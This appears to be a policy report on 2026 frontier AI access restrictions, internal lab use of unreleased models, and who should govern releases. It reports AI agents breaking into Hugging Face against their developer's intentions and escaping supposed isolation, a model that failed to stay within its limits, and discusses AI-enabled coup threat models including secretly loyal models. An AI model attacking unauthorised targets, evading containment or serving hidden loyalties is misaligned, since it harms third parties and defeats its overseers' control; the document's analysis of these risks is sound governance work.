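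Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic in June that France's certification scheme for cloud services protects customers against some risks, such as a supplier's "kill switch". But he said it can't guarantee access if a foreign government blocks the export of the technology. He wanted European alternatives but thought complete self-sufficiency would make no sense.

A supplier's promise has the same weakness. According to RUSI, Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The pledge helps, but a hospital that has lost service can't wait for a judgment. Data centres abroad wouldn't guarantee access either. Anthropic is considering training models in Australia, but the June directive applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, so the location of the computers didn't protect them.

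### Open weights as insurance

In June, Anthropic and the US government put limits on Fable 5. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that these limits would lead businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else could switch off, making open models a more attractive investment.

Ng compared this with other supply chains. China's chip industry made slow progress for decades, then sped up once the United States restricted its access to chips. The United States looked harder for other sources of rare earth minerals after China threatened its supply. Ng admitted that training a frontier model is difficult and that the new efforts might not succeed. He also thought export controls on Fable 5 were inappropriate, because he didn't believe Anthropic had built anything like a bomb.

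Open weights solve the problem he describes. A ministry that has downloaded a model to its own machines can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or at the company that made it. The ministry still needs chips and electricity, and it has no claim to the next version. Since no model in the November roundup came with open weights, a country that relies on open models could end up with outdated ones.

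Open models are also only a partial substitute. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A school system could probably switch to an open model without much trouble, but a national cyber agency would lose a good deal of capability.

The reply to Ng is that nobody can switch off an open model after a mistake, either. If testers discover a month after release that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the developer of a closed model can block those requests that afternoon, but the developer of an open one can only publish a warning, which also tells attackers what to look for. CERT-EU warns in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that as open-weight models catch up, their hacking abilities will reach malicious actors along with everyone else.

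Ng may be right that Fable 5 posed no such danger, in which case the off switch protected nobody in June. But governments have to choose a policy before they know which future models will be dangerous. The sensible compromise is to publish the weights of models whose worst abilities are already widely available, which gives other countries a fallback and adds little risk. For stronger models, an allied government could hold a guarded copy under an agreement that limits when either side may withdraw it. Each copy would give thieves another target, so this could work for a few countries but is unlikely to work for 190.

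### Would foreign access serve Americans too?

A US official who cares only about Americans might still want foreign defenders to have the best tools, because they may find flaws in products that Americans use.

Poland's cyber emergency team, CERT Polska (2026), had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, through an OpenAI programme for government agencies. It used them to search the software of MikroTik routers in an isolated laboratory and found six flaws, two of which an attacker could combine to take over a router from the internet. MikroTik is a Latvian company, but it sells its routers around the world, including in the United States (Malwarebytes, *MikroTik router flaws allow takeover without a password*, 2026). On 10 September the US cyber agency CISA added two of the MikroTik flaws to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the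 Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026).

So Polish work helped American defenders, but attackers were already using the flaws by 2 September, a day before MikroTik released its patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). It is also unclear how much the special access added, since OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 generally available in July.

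In a smaller example, ENISA worked with an OpenAI model and found four flaws in the code of an EU project, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The most serious could have let an attacker reuse an old recovery link to take over an account in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking security flaws. All four now have fixes that anyone running the program can install.

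The official should weigh the damage to Americans that a foreign agency's access would prevent against the damage a leak would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency would find 20 serious flaws in a year that American teams would have missed, 15 of them in products Americans use, and that repairing each of those 15 would spare Americans $1 million in expected damage. The benefit to Americans is then $15 million. If there is a 0.5% chance that the agency leaks its access, and a leak would cost Americans $1 billion, the expected loss is $5 million, so she should admit the agency. If the agency is careless and the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, so she should refuse.

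She might also count the loss to American spies. Stanciuc reports that US agencies have tested Mythos for espionage as well as defence, and a foreign ministry that repairs its systems is harder to spy on. That loss could justify withholding help with systems only a rival government uses, but it is a much weaker reason to leave a flaw in a router that American offices also use.

The gain shrinks if foreign and American teams find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's core, complained in May that its security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same problems. Monthly security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source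 for the AI Era*. Foreign defenders would therefore add most by searching software that American teams neglect, as the Poles did. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is meant to create a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and American infrastructure. Letting foreign agencies report to it could reduce the duplication.

Access also does less for foreigners, and so for Americans who deal with them, if nobody installs the patches. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45% of the EU firms that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. An American company with a European supplier could also be harmed by that delay. Help with testing and installing patches may be more useful to such a supplier than a place in Glasswing.

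## May a lab use capabilities that it keeps from the public?

Most limits on access apply only to people outside the lab, so a lab that keeps a model from customers can usually still use it to design drugs, write software or train the next model. The US ban of June 2026 was unusual because it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, found that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The public first got a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on 9 June, at least fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff had one.

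### What labs do with unreleased models

Outsiders can see this work best in mathematics, because labs like to publish the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems in February. In May the company announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra then produced ten more results before the model's release, using roughly $2,000 of computing.

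On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all produced by a model it had not released or named. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, chosen the results it thought significant, and grouped them into 372 families of related papers (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy, so outsiders mainly lacked access to the model rather than computing power.

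These are OpenAI's own claims. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported within days that several papers had been retracted or amended.

Mathematicians can use any results that turn out to be correct, since OpenAI published the papers under an open licence. But they can't run the model on their own problems or see the prompts behind the results. This lack of access also makes disputes hard to settle. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but OpenAI denies it.

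OpenAI benefits too. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes such results as marketing for the labs' smartest models, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

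Labs also use their models to build better ones. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went, or how much of it used unreleased models. If the figure is roughly right, building better models is the internal use that matters most, because a lab that builds its next model faster can get further ahead each time.

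### Dangerous customers and dangerous models

A lab that calls a model too dangerous for other people can often use it without being hypocritical. Anthropic blocks some biology requests because a customer might be designing a poison. Its own protein designers don't create that danger when they work on a drug, as long as colleagues can see what they are doing. Similarly, a pharmacist isn't being inconsistent when she handles medicines that she won't sell without a prescription.

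This defence fails when the danger comes from the model itself. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it. Shelving the release protects customers from the model, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model might do while OpenAI's staff are using it.

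That danger had already become real in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Because the attack happened during a test, a promise by OpenAI never to sell the model would not have protected Hugging Face.

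METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned about this gap in most labs' safety frameworks. Testing a product just before release works for cars and toys because the main risk is to the buyer. An AI model can harm people who never use it, for instance if someone steals the weights or an employee misuses them. A lab therefore needs to test a model before relying on it internally, and again before release.

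In a third case, the lab does nothing dangerous or illegal, but its advantage hurts other people. Suppose a lab had a model that could run most of a software company. It could start companies in dozens of industries, or demand large stakes in other people's companies in return for access, while competitors had to use a weaker model. The lab would then be profiting from withholding the model on safety grounds. Jeremy Howard's complaint about Fable 5's limit on AI development describes a milder version of this problem.

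### How exclusive access could concentrate power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work that a plotter now needs willing people to do.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three factors that raise the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their interests, then wait for armies and governments to adopt it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion.

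The risk most directly tied to withholding a model is exclusive access, where only one group can use it. If a lab's models took over most of its research and the lab pulled well ahead of its rivals, its chief executive could set thousands of copies to finding flaws in military networks or planning how to win over key officials. This work once required human experts, some of whom would have refused or told a journalist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar worry, that a company could build up enormous power through internal use without outsiders noticing. The same danger arises when a state, which already has an army, has exclusive access to a model.

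Releasing a model to the public wouldn't help with secret loyalties. A model that secretly serves one person is more dangerous when everybody uses it, so the remedy for this problem is to inspect the model.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That is one researcher's judgement, and it covers all three routes, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a lab seizes power with a model it has withheld.

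Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access to them. A lab with a hacking model, for example, could share it with other developers and more than one branch of government. Each could then use the model to defend itself, and would better understand what the lab could do.

One objection is that no lab now has exclusive access to such capabilities. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced mathematical advances of their own, and that one of these advances came from an unreleased research version of a model. Competition makes a takeover by one company much less likely, but that protection would weaken if one lab automated its research first. And if three labs have similar unreleased models, access is still limited to those three.

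Labs also still need their employees. Anthropic reports that Claude led about a quarter of its research work in August, and the people who do the rest can object or resign. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup from inside a lab is close, but it is less reassuring about the future because Claude's share rose quickly.

Sharing a dangerous capability can reduce expected harm, even though it creates more chances for a leak, which is the most serious objection to sharing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab holding a hacking model alone has a 2% chance each year of abusing it to gain power, which would do $100 billion of harm, and a 1% chance of leaking it, which would do $10 billion. The expected harm is $2.1 billion a year. If four parties hold the model and can check one another, the chance of abuse might fall to 0.5%, while the chance of at least one leak rises to about 4%. The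 expected harm is then about $0.9 billion a year.

Now suppose the model designs pathogens and a leak would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion with one holder and about $4.4 billion with four. The lab shouldn't share that model, even though the danger of abuse is the same as before. The case for sharing is therefore much stronger for abilities that recipients can use to protect themselves, such as finding software flaws, than for abilities with no quick defence.

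### What a lab owes when release would be unsafe

When sharing a model would be too dangerous, a lab can at least tell people that it exists. Knowing this lets officials and possible targets prepare, and it doesn't help anyone write an exploit. The public first learned about Mythos from a data leak in March, which is a poor substitute for an announcement.

Disclosing a capability can speed up rivals, though. By its own account, OpenAI started using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing. A lab could reduce this effect by telling officials immediately and the public a few months later. IAPS has proposed a similar early-warning process, which would decide in advance who hears first about a newly discovered dangerous capability.

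People also need to know roughly what the model can do. A lab can describe this without publishing attack code, but it will be tempted to report only the successes. A useful summary would include the failures and compare the model with the best one the public can buy.

An outside auditor could check that summary, and should also see records of who used the model, for what and with how much computing power. Unlike test scores, those records might reveal that a chief executive was secretly using a tenth of the company's computers to plan a political campaign. The auditor would have to be able to report to someone other than the chief executive.

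Whether the lab should limit its own use depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is misuse by customers, ordinary precautions may be enough, such as giving access only to staff who need it and requiring two people to approve sensitive work. If the model itself is unreliable, staff should work under restrictions at least as strict as those a customer would face, because they often use it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI accepted something like this in September, when it announced a pause in most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Using a model to train its successor is the hardest case, because the effects reach everyone however careful the staff are. The section "How should expectations change as models grow more powerful?" covers calls to slow that work down.

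A lab can fairly reply that it has to use a model internally to find out whether release is safe. That justifies testing, but not months of profitable work under the name of testing, and the two are hard to tell apart. OpenAI's evaluation on 4,000 mathematics problems, for example, also produced hundreds of papers and a great deal of publicity. A rule based on how long and how heavily a lab uses a model would be easier to enforce than one based on the lab's stated purpose.

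### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to requiring notice. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model bypasses human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

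The public can't read those summaries. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, so a lab could use a model internally for years without publishing one. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A lab that used a secret model to dominate an industry or gain political influence would probably not have to report that use.

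New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gaps. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law lets officials stop a lab from using a model internally.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to guard its weights against their own staff as well as outsiders. But the main report on a model is due only when the company puts the model on the European market. The Act's preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It is unclear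 whether training a successor that the lab will later sell counts as essential.

Maheshwari and colleagues have designed one report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A lab would write the report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model, to argue that internal use was safe. The report covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves and an employee who misuses it, and considers the means, motive and opportunity for each. Most of the information about employees would go only to regulators, which is sensible because a public list of weak controls would help a thief. The approach works less well if the person who might misuse the model runs the company, since he could influence the report's contents.

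### Do slower releases widen the gap?

Some people worry that delaying releases for safety leaves the public further and further behind the labs. If a lab's best model improves by *r* points a month on some scale of ability and reaches the public *d* months later, the public is *r* × *d* points behind. At 2 points a month, lengthening the delay from three months to six widens the gap from 6 points to 12.

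But the gap also reaches 12 points if the delay stays at three months and the lab's research speeds up to 4 points a month. If the lab has less money for research because it can't sell its new model, and progress falls to 1 point a month, a six-month delay leaves the gap at 6 points. The worry is therefore justified when releases slow down and research doesn't. Rival labs also affect the gap, because the public can use the best model that any company sells.

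The known delays don't show a clear trend. GPT-4's six-month delay was longer than the Mythos class's delay of about fifteen weeks, though models may have improved more in those fifteen weeks. Including exploit writing and the mathematics model would make recent delays look longer, since neither had a release date when its developer last discussed it.

Nobody seems to have regularly measured the gap in ability between labs' internal and public models. Anthropic's scores for Fable and Mythos compare two products that it provides to different outsiders, and leave out anything that only its staff can use. Benchmarks run by outsiders leave this out too. A lab could measure the gap by running its best internal model and its best public one on the same tests every three months, with an auditor to confirm which models it used. OpenAI could start by publishing how many of its 4,000 mathematics problems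 GPT-6 Astra solves with the same amount of computing.

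## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

In 2026 the labs and US officials made nearly all the decisions about whether to sell access to models with dangerous abilities, who got access first and how long everyone else waited. Some of these decisions may have been right, but that alone doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for other people.

### What makes power legitimate

Philosophers usually ask what makes a government legitimate, but the same question applies to a company. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He asks what someone uses power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right person to have it. A lab could have an excellent reason to withhold a model's ability to write exploits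 and still choose arbitrarily which partners get access to it.

Lazar thinks people who hold power must use no more of it than their purpose requires. They must follow clear rules that are known in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone they decide against see the evidence and respond. Others must also be able to challenge their decisions and, ultimately, replace them. When the stakes are high, Lazar thinks the right to govern other people has to come from democratic authorisation, and that being good at the job doesn't confer it.

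A lab could reply that it governs nobody and is only choosing its customers. Lazar accepts that people can have power over others without owing them a fair procedure. If you love someone who doesn't love you, they have power over you, but whom they love is up to them. A lab that decides who gets a slightly better writing assistant is in much the same position. Project Glasswing is harder to defend this way, because Anthropic's choices affected which organisations could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

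Lazar also argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether powerful people are acting legitimately. Suppose a town secretly picks 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. She can't prove she is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you. A hospital that learns it isn't on an approved list is in a similar position if it can't find out who wrote the list or why.

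This gives powerful people a duty to explain themselves, mainly to the whole political community and not only to the person they turned down. They don't have to explain every decision or technical detail. A lab could meet most of this duty by publishing how it selects partners and who can overrule its choices.

Even if a lab makes good decisions, it matters whether it had the authority to make them. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can justify using power without proper authority, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic choosing the partners itself in April 2026, when no public body was ready to do so, but it gets weaker the more time there has been to set one up.

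His account is less helpful across borders, because authorisation comes from a political community and a Kenyan bank has no vote on who is US president or who runs Anthropic.

### When the most optimistic lab decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why leaving each lab to decide for itself would be a problem even if every lab cared only about the common good. Suppose five labs each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and any of them can release theirs. Each estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and each can be wrong. If four hold back and the fifth releases its model, the ability becomes available anyway, so the lab with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

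If each of *N* labs has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be a good idea, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With five labs and a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. No lab has to be reckless for this to happen. In this model, the labs also aren't trying to make money, and a lab that expects to profit from release would probably make the mistake more often.

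The reverse problem arises when any one actor can block a release. Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%.

The table compares four ways for five labs to decide, assuming that each has a 10% chance of misjudging a release in either direction and that their errors are independent.

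| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any lab can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| One lab decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A majority vote does best here because three labs would have to make the same mistake, but this depends heavily on the labs making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, every figure in the table would be 10%. Real labs fall somewhere between full independence and this case, since they use many of the same benchmarks and hire from the same small group of researchers. If half of each lab's 10% came from a shared flaw, the chance that at least one lab released a harmful model would be about 28%, and a majority vote would still approve it about 5% of the time. Adding voters is therefore less useful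 than having someone run a different test.

In June, US officials came close to giving several agencies a veto over a model's release. SAN (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed OpenAI's Sam Altman to get other agencies' approval for GPT-5.6 before even a limited release. If four offices each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe release, and any one of them could stop it, they would block it about 34% of the time.

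Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position share their evidence first. If they still disagree, each should be more cautious than it would be alone. In one version of their model, where estimates of the benefit are typically off by 1 point, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates any benefit. With two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 points, and with four, at least 1 point.

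An actor can also keep its own opinion and let somebody else decide. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards release. But everyone would then depend on one person's judgement, so the paper favours deferring to existing institutions, such as laws that specify who decides.

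The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this argument, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Edward Snowden, for example, exposed the NSA's phone records programme when most people who knew about it kept quiet. So it makes sense to distinguish exposing an abuse of power from releasing a dangerous tool.

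The case for a shared decision is strongest for open weights, because no lab can undo their release. A lab that offers a model through an API may do only limited damage if it makes a mistake.

### Labs and presidents

Labs have the best claim to decide if the criteria are knowledge and speed. Their main fault is that they make money from the products they are judging. The people who bear the risk also haven't authorised them to decide. Customers can leave a lab they dislike, but that doesn't help a hospital that wants an ability only one lab's model has.

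A president can act almost as quickly and also has classified information about attackers. Unlike a lab's leaders, the president is elected by voters. But elections are an imprecise check on a decision about one model, particularly if voters never learn what was decided.

The main problem with leaving this decision to the president is that it gives him leverage over the labs. A lab earns nothing from a model it can't release, so an administration that controls releases can ask for favours in return for approval, as the James Madison Institute warns. It points to China, where officials introduced a registry of algorithms as a light requirement for products already on sale. They later began withholding approval until satisfied with a model's safety and politics.

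American officials have no such rule, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend. But the Chinese case shows how a duty to register can become a duty to get permission. Retaliation is a real danger in the United States too. In August a federal judge found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although an appeals court upheld a related measure under a different statute.

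### A regulator with a statute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify new aircraft before airlines can fly them. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

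A regulator of this kind could meet most of Lazar's conditions. Congress would authorise it, companies would know the rules in advance, and courts could check whether the regulator followed them. It could also hire specialists whose income doesn't depend on a model's sales.

The main weakness of a regulator is that it may know too little and move too slowly, and Amodei raises both problems himself. The 737 MAX shows how serious a lack of knowledge can be. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI changes much faster than aircraft, so an AI regulator would be even more tempted to rely on the labs' own staff.

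Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that critics will accuse the company of proposing strict rules to preserve its dominance. The worry is reasonable, because a $5 million test is a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a new competitor. However, the proposal would also let officials block Anthropic's own models, so the company would be giving up some control. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for a small developer's first tests.

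### Auditors, judges and citizens

An independent body could judge models without depending on sales or votes. OpenAI published a plan for outside evaluation eight days before Anthropic published one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan. An evaluator that can't block a release can still embarrass a lab, but only if it can publish its findings.

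According to SmarterX, former White House adviser Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, prefers government-certified auditors who would check each lab against its own published safety framework. These audits could start quickly because the frameworks already exist. But an auditor would have to pass a lab that followed its framework, even if the framework was very weak.

The main weakness of independent bodies is that they may favor whoever pays them. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that soon failed. Paying auditors through a public fund or a levy on all labs would be safer than letting each lab hire its own. Auditors also have no special right to say how much risk the public should accept, so they are better suited to establishing facts than to making the final decision.

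Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons, so they are the best check on whether somebody else followed the rules. They are less suited to making the decision themselves, mainly because they wait for someone to sue and then take a long time. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted nineteen days, far less than most lawsuits. Judges also depend heavily on what officials tell them about national security.

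On grounds of consent, citizens have the strongest claim to decide. How much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk is a question of values, and an engineer has no more authority over it than a nurse. An assembly of randomly chosen people can study such a question before answering. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum.

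That process took well over a year, which is too long for decisions about individual models. Whoever chooses the question and the experts can also influence the answer. A referendum would involve far more people, but most of them would have little time to study the issue. An assembly could sensibly advise Congress every few years on the standard a regulator should apply.

These candidates can share the job, and none of them should do all of it. Congress could set the standard, and a regulator could apply it using evidence from outside testers. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and labs could run their own products within the rules.

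If such a regulator received a report like the one that led to the June shutdown, it could suspend the affected ability for seven days and give the lab the report at once. Independent testers would check whether weaker models could do the same thing. By the seventh day the regulator would have to lift the suspension or extend it with written reasons, which the lab could challenge in court. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government instead sent Anthropic a letter without details of the concern and gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

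### Five questions for a fair procedure

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes judging the American system by questions that it argues a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The first column below lists these questions, and the second summarises the procedure she wants.

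| Question | What a fair procedure would provide | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of dangerous ability and a stated standard of evidence | A classified benchmark and an unpublished threshold |
| How long can review last? | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific law | Up to 30 days on paper, with no public rule on extensions |
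| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria for eligibility | About 100 approved organisations and no published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a path out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | A directive that didn't explain its specific concern |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | An unpublished framework |

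The government does badly on all five. In June it could say it was improvising, because Mythos was new and the agencies were still writing the framework. Both restrictions on public releases also ended within three weeks. But officials finished the framework in August, and the emergency doesn't explain why it was still secret in December.

De Mooy's second demand is the most debatable. If models are released by default when the review deadline passes, a dangerous one could go on sale because an understaffed agency ran out of time. Without a deadline, though, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. Allowing one extension, with written reasons, would be a reasonable compromise. She also wants every review to end in one of a few defined results, such as approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length, so that the company gets a clear answer.

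Her first demand is harder to meet than it looks. Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can measure it before training, but later training can make a model much more capable without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities.

Ball had described the problem before the June shutdown. When the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more organisations, he called the result an "informal, highly improvised" licensing regime, as MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos* reports. In his June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, apparently not even the administration. This is a more serious complaint than calling the system a licensing regime, because a company can't follow a rule that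 nobody has written.

Critics with quite different politics object to the system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it licensing in disguise and expects companies that refuse the tests to face retaliation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often supports stricter AI policy, objected in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* to opaque, case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is a good standard, and it should also apply to Anthropic's own decisions about access. A hospital that the company leaves out of Glasswing has no more right to reasons or an appeal than Anthropic had in June.

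### What should stay secret?

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. A public benchmark might also show foreign governments which attacks American agencies can recognise. It would also help attackers if someone published a working bypass of a model's safeguards before the company had fixed it.

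These reasons for secrecy apply to the tests and their detailed results, but not to how long a review may last or how a company can appeal. They are also poor reasons to withhold a bypass from the company that has to fix it. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long combined secrecy with public thresholds. For decades, the government published the encryption strength that would make a product subject to export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

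Secrecy also favours the large companies that have read the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this complaint when they asked the White House to publish the framework. Their complaint is partly about Lazar's requirement to treat like cases alike.

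Most small developers probably don't build models near the threshold today, as the government could point out, but they still need to know where it is before they spend money on training. Investors also may not fund a company that could face a review nobody can describe.

### What the encryption fight settled

American officials have tried to control access to powerful software before. In the early 1990s the government treated as a weapon strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN, he would first have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence.

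Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. In 1999 an appeals panel found the limits on publication unconstitutional. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the rules set no firm deadline for a final answer, and that applicants could not seek review in court. De Mooy makes similar complaints about the 2026 system.

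But the appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules again before the rehearing, and the case ended a few years later without a final appellate ruling. So even the encryption dispute ended mainly because the government changed its policy.

The case settles even less about AI models, because programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects the distribution of weights. SAN cites Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who sees no reason to assume that it does.

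Fable 5's users never receive its weights, so a ruling that weights are speech might not have stopped the June directive. Such a ruling would matter much more to a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights, as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. A company that lost access in June has sued over the directive, but it disputes what the export-control law covers and doesn't rely on the First Amendment.

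The government also has a stronger reason to control a model that writes exploits than it had to control encryption, because such a model can help its user attack someone else. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, and keeping it weak left ordinary people easier to spy on.

Congress would still have to draft a licensing law carefully. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how developers might challenge one under the First Amendment, administrative law and due process. It concludes that due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. For instance, the law could let a developer keep selling a model that has passed the tests unless officials hold a hearing.

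### Whom do Americans trust?

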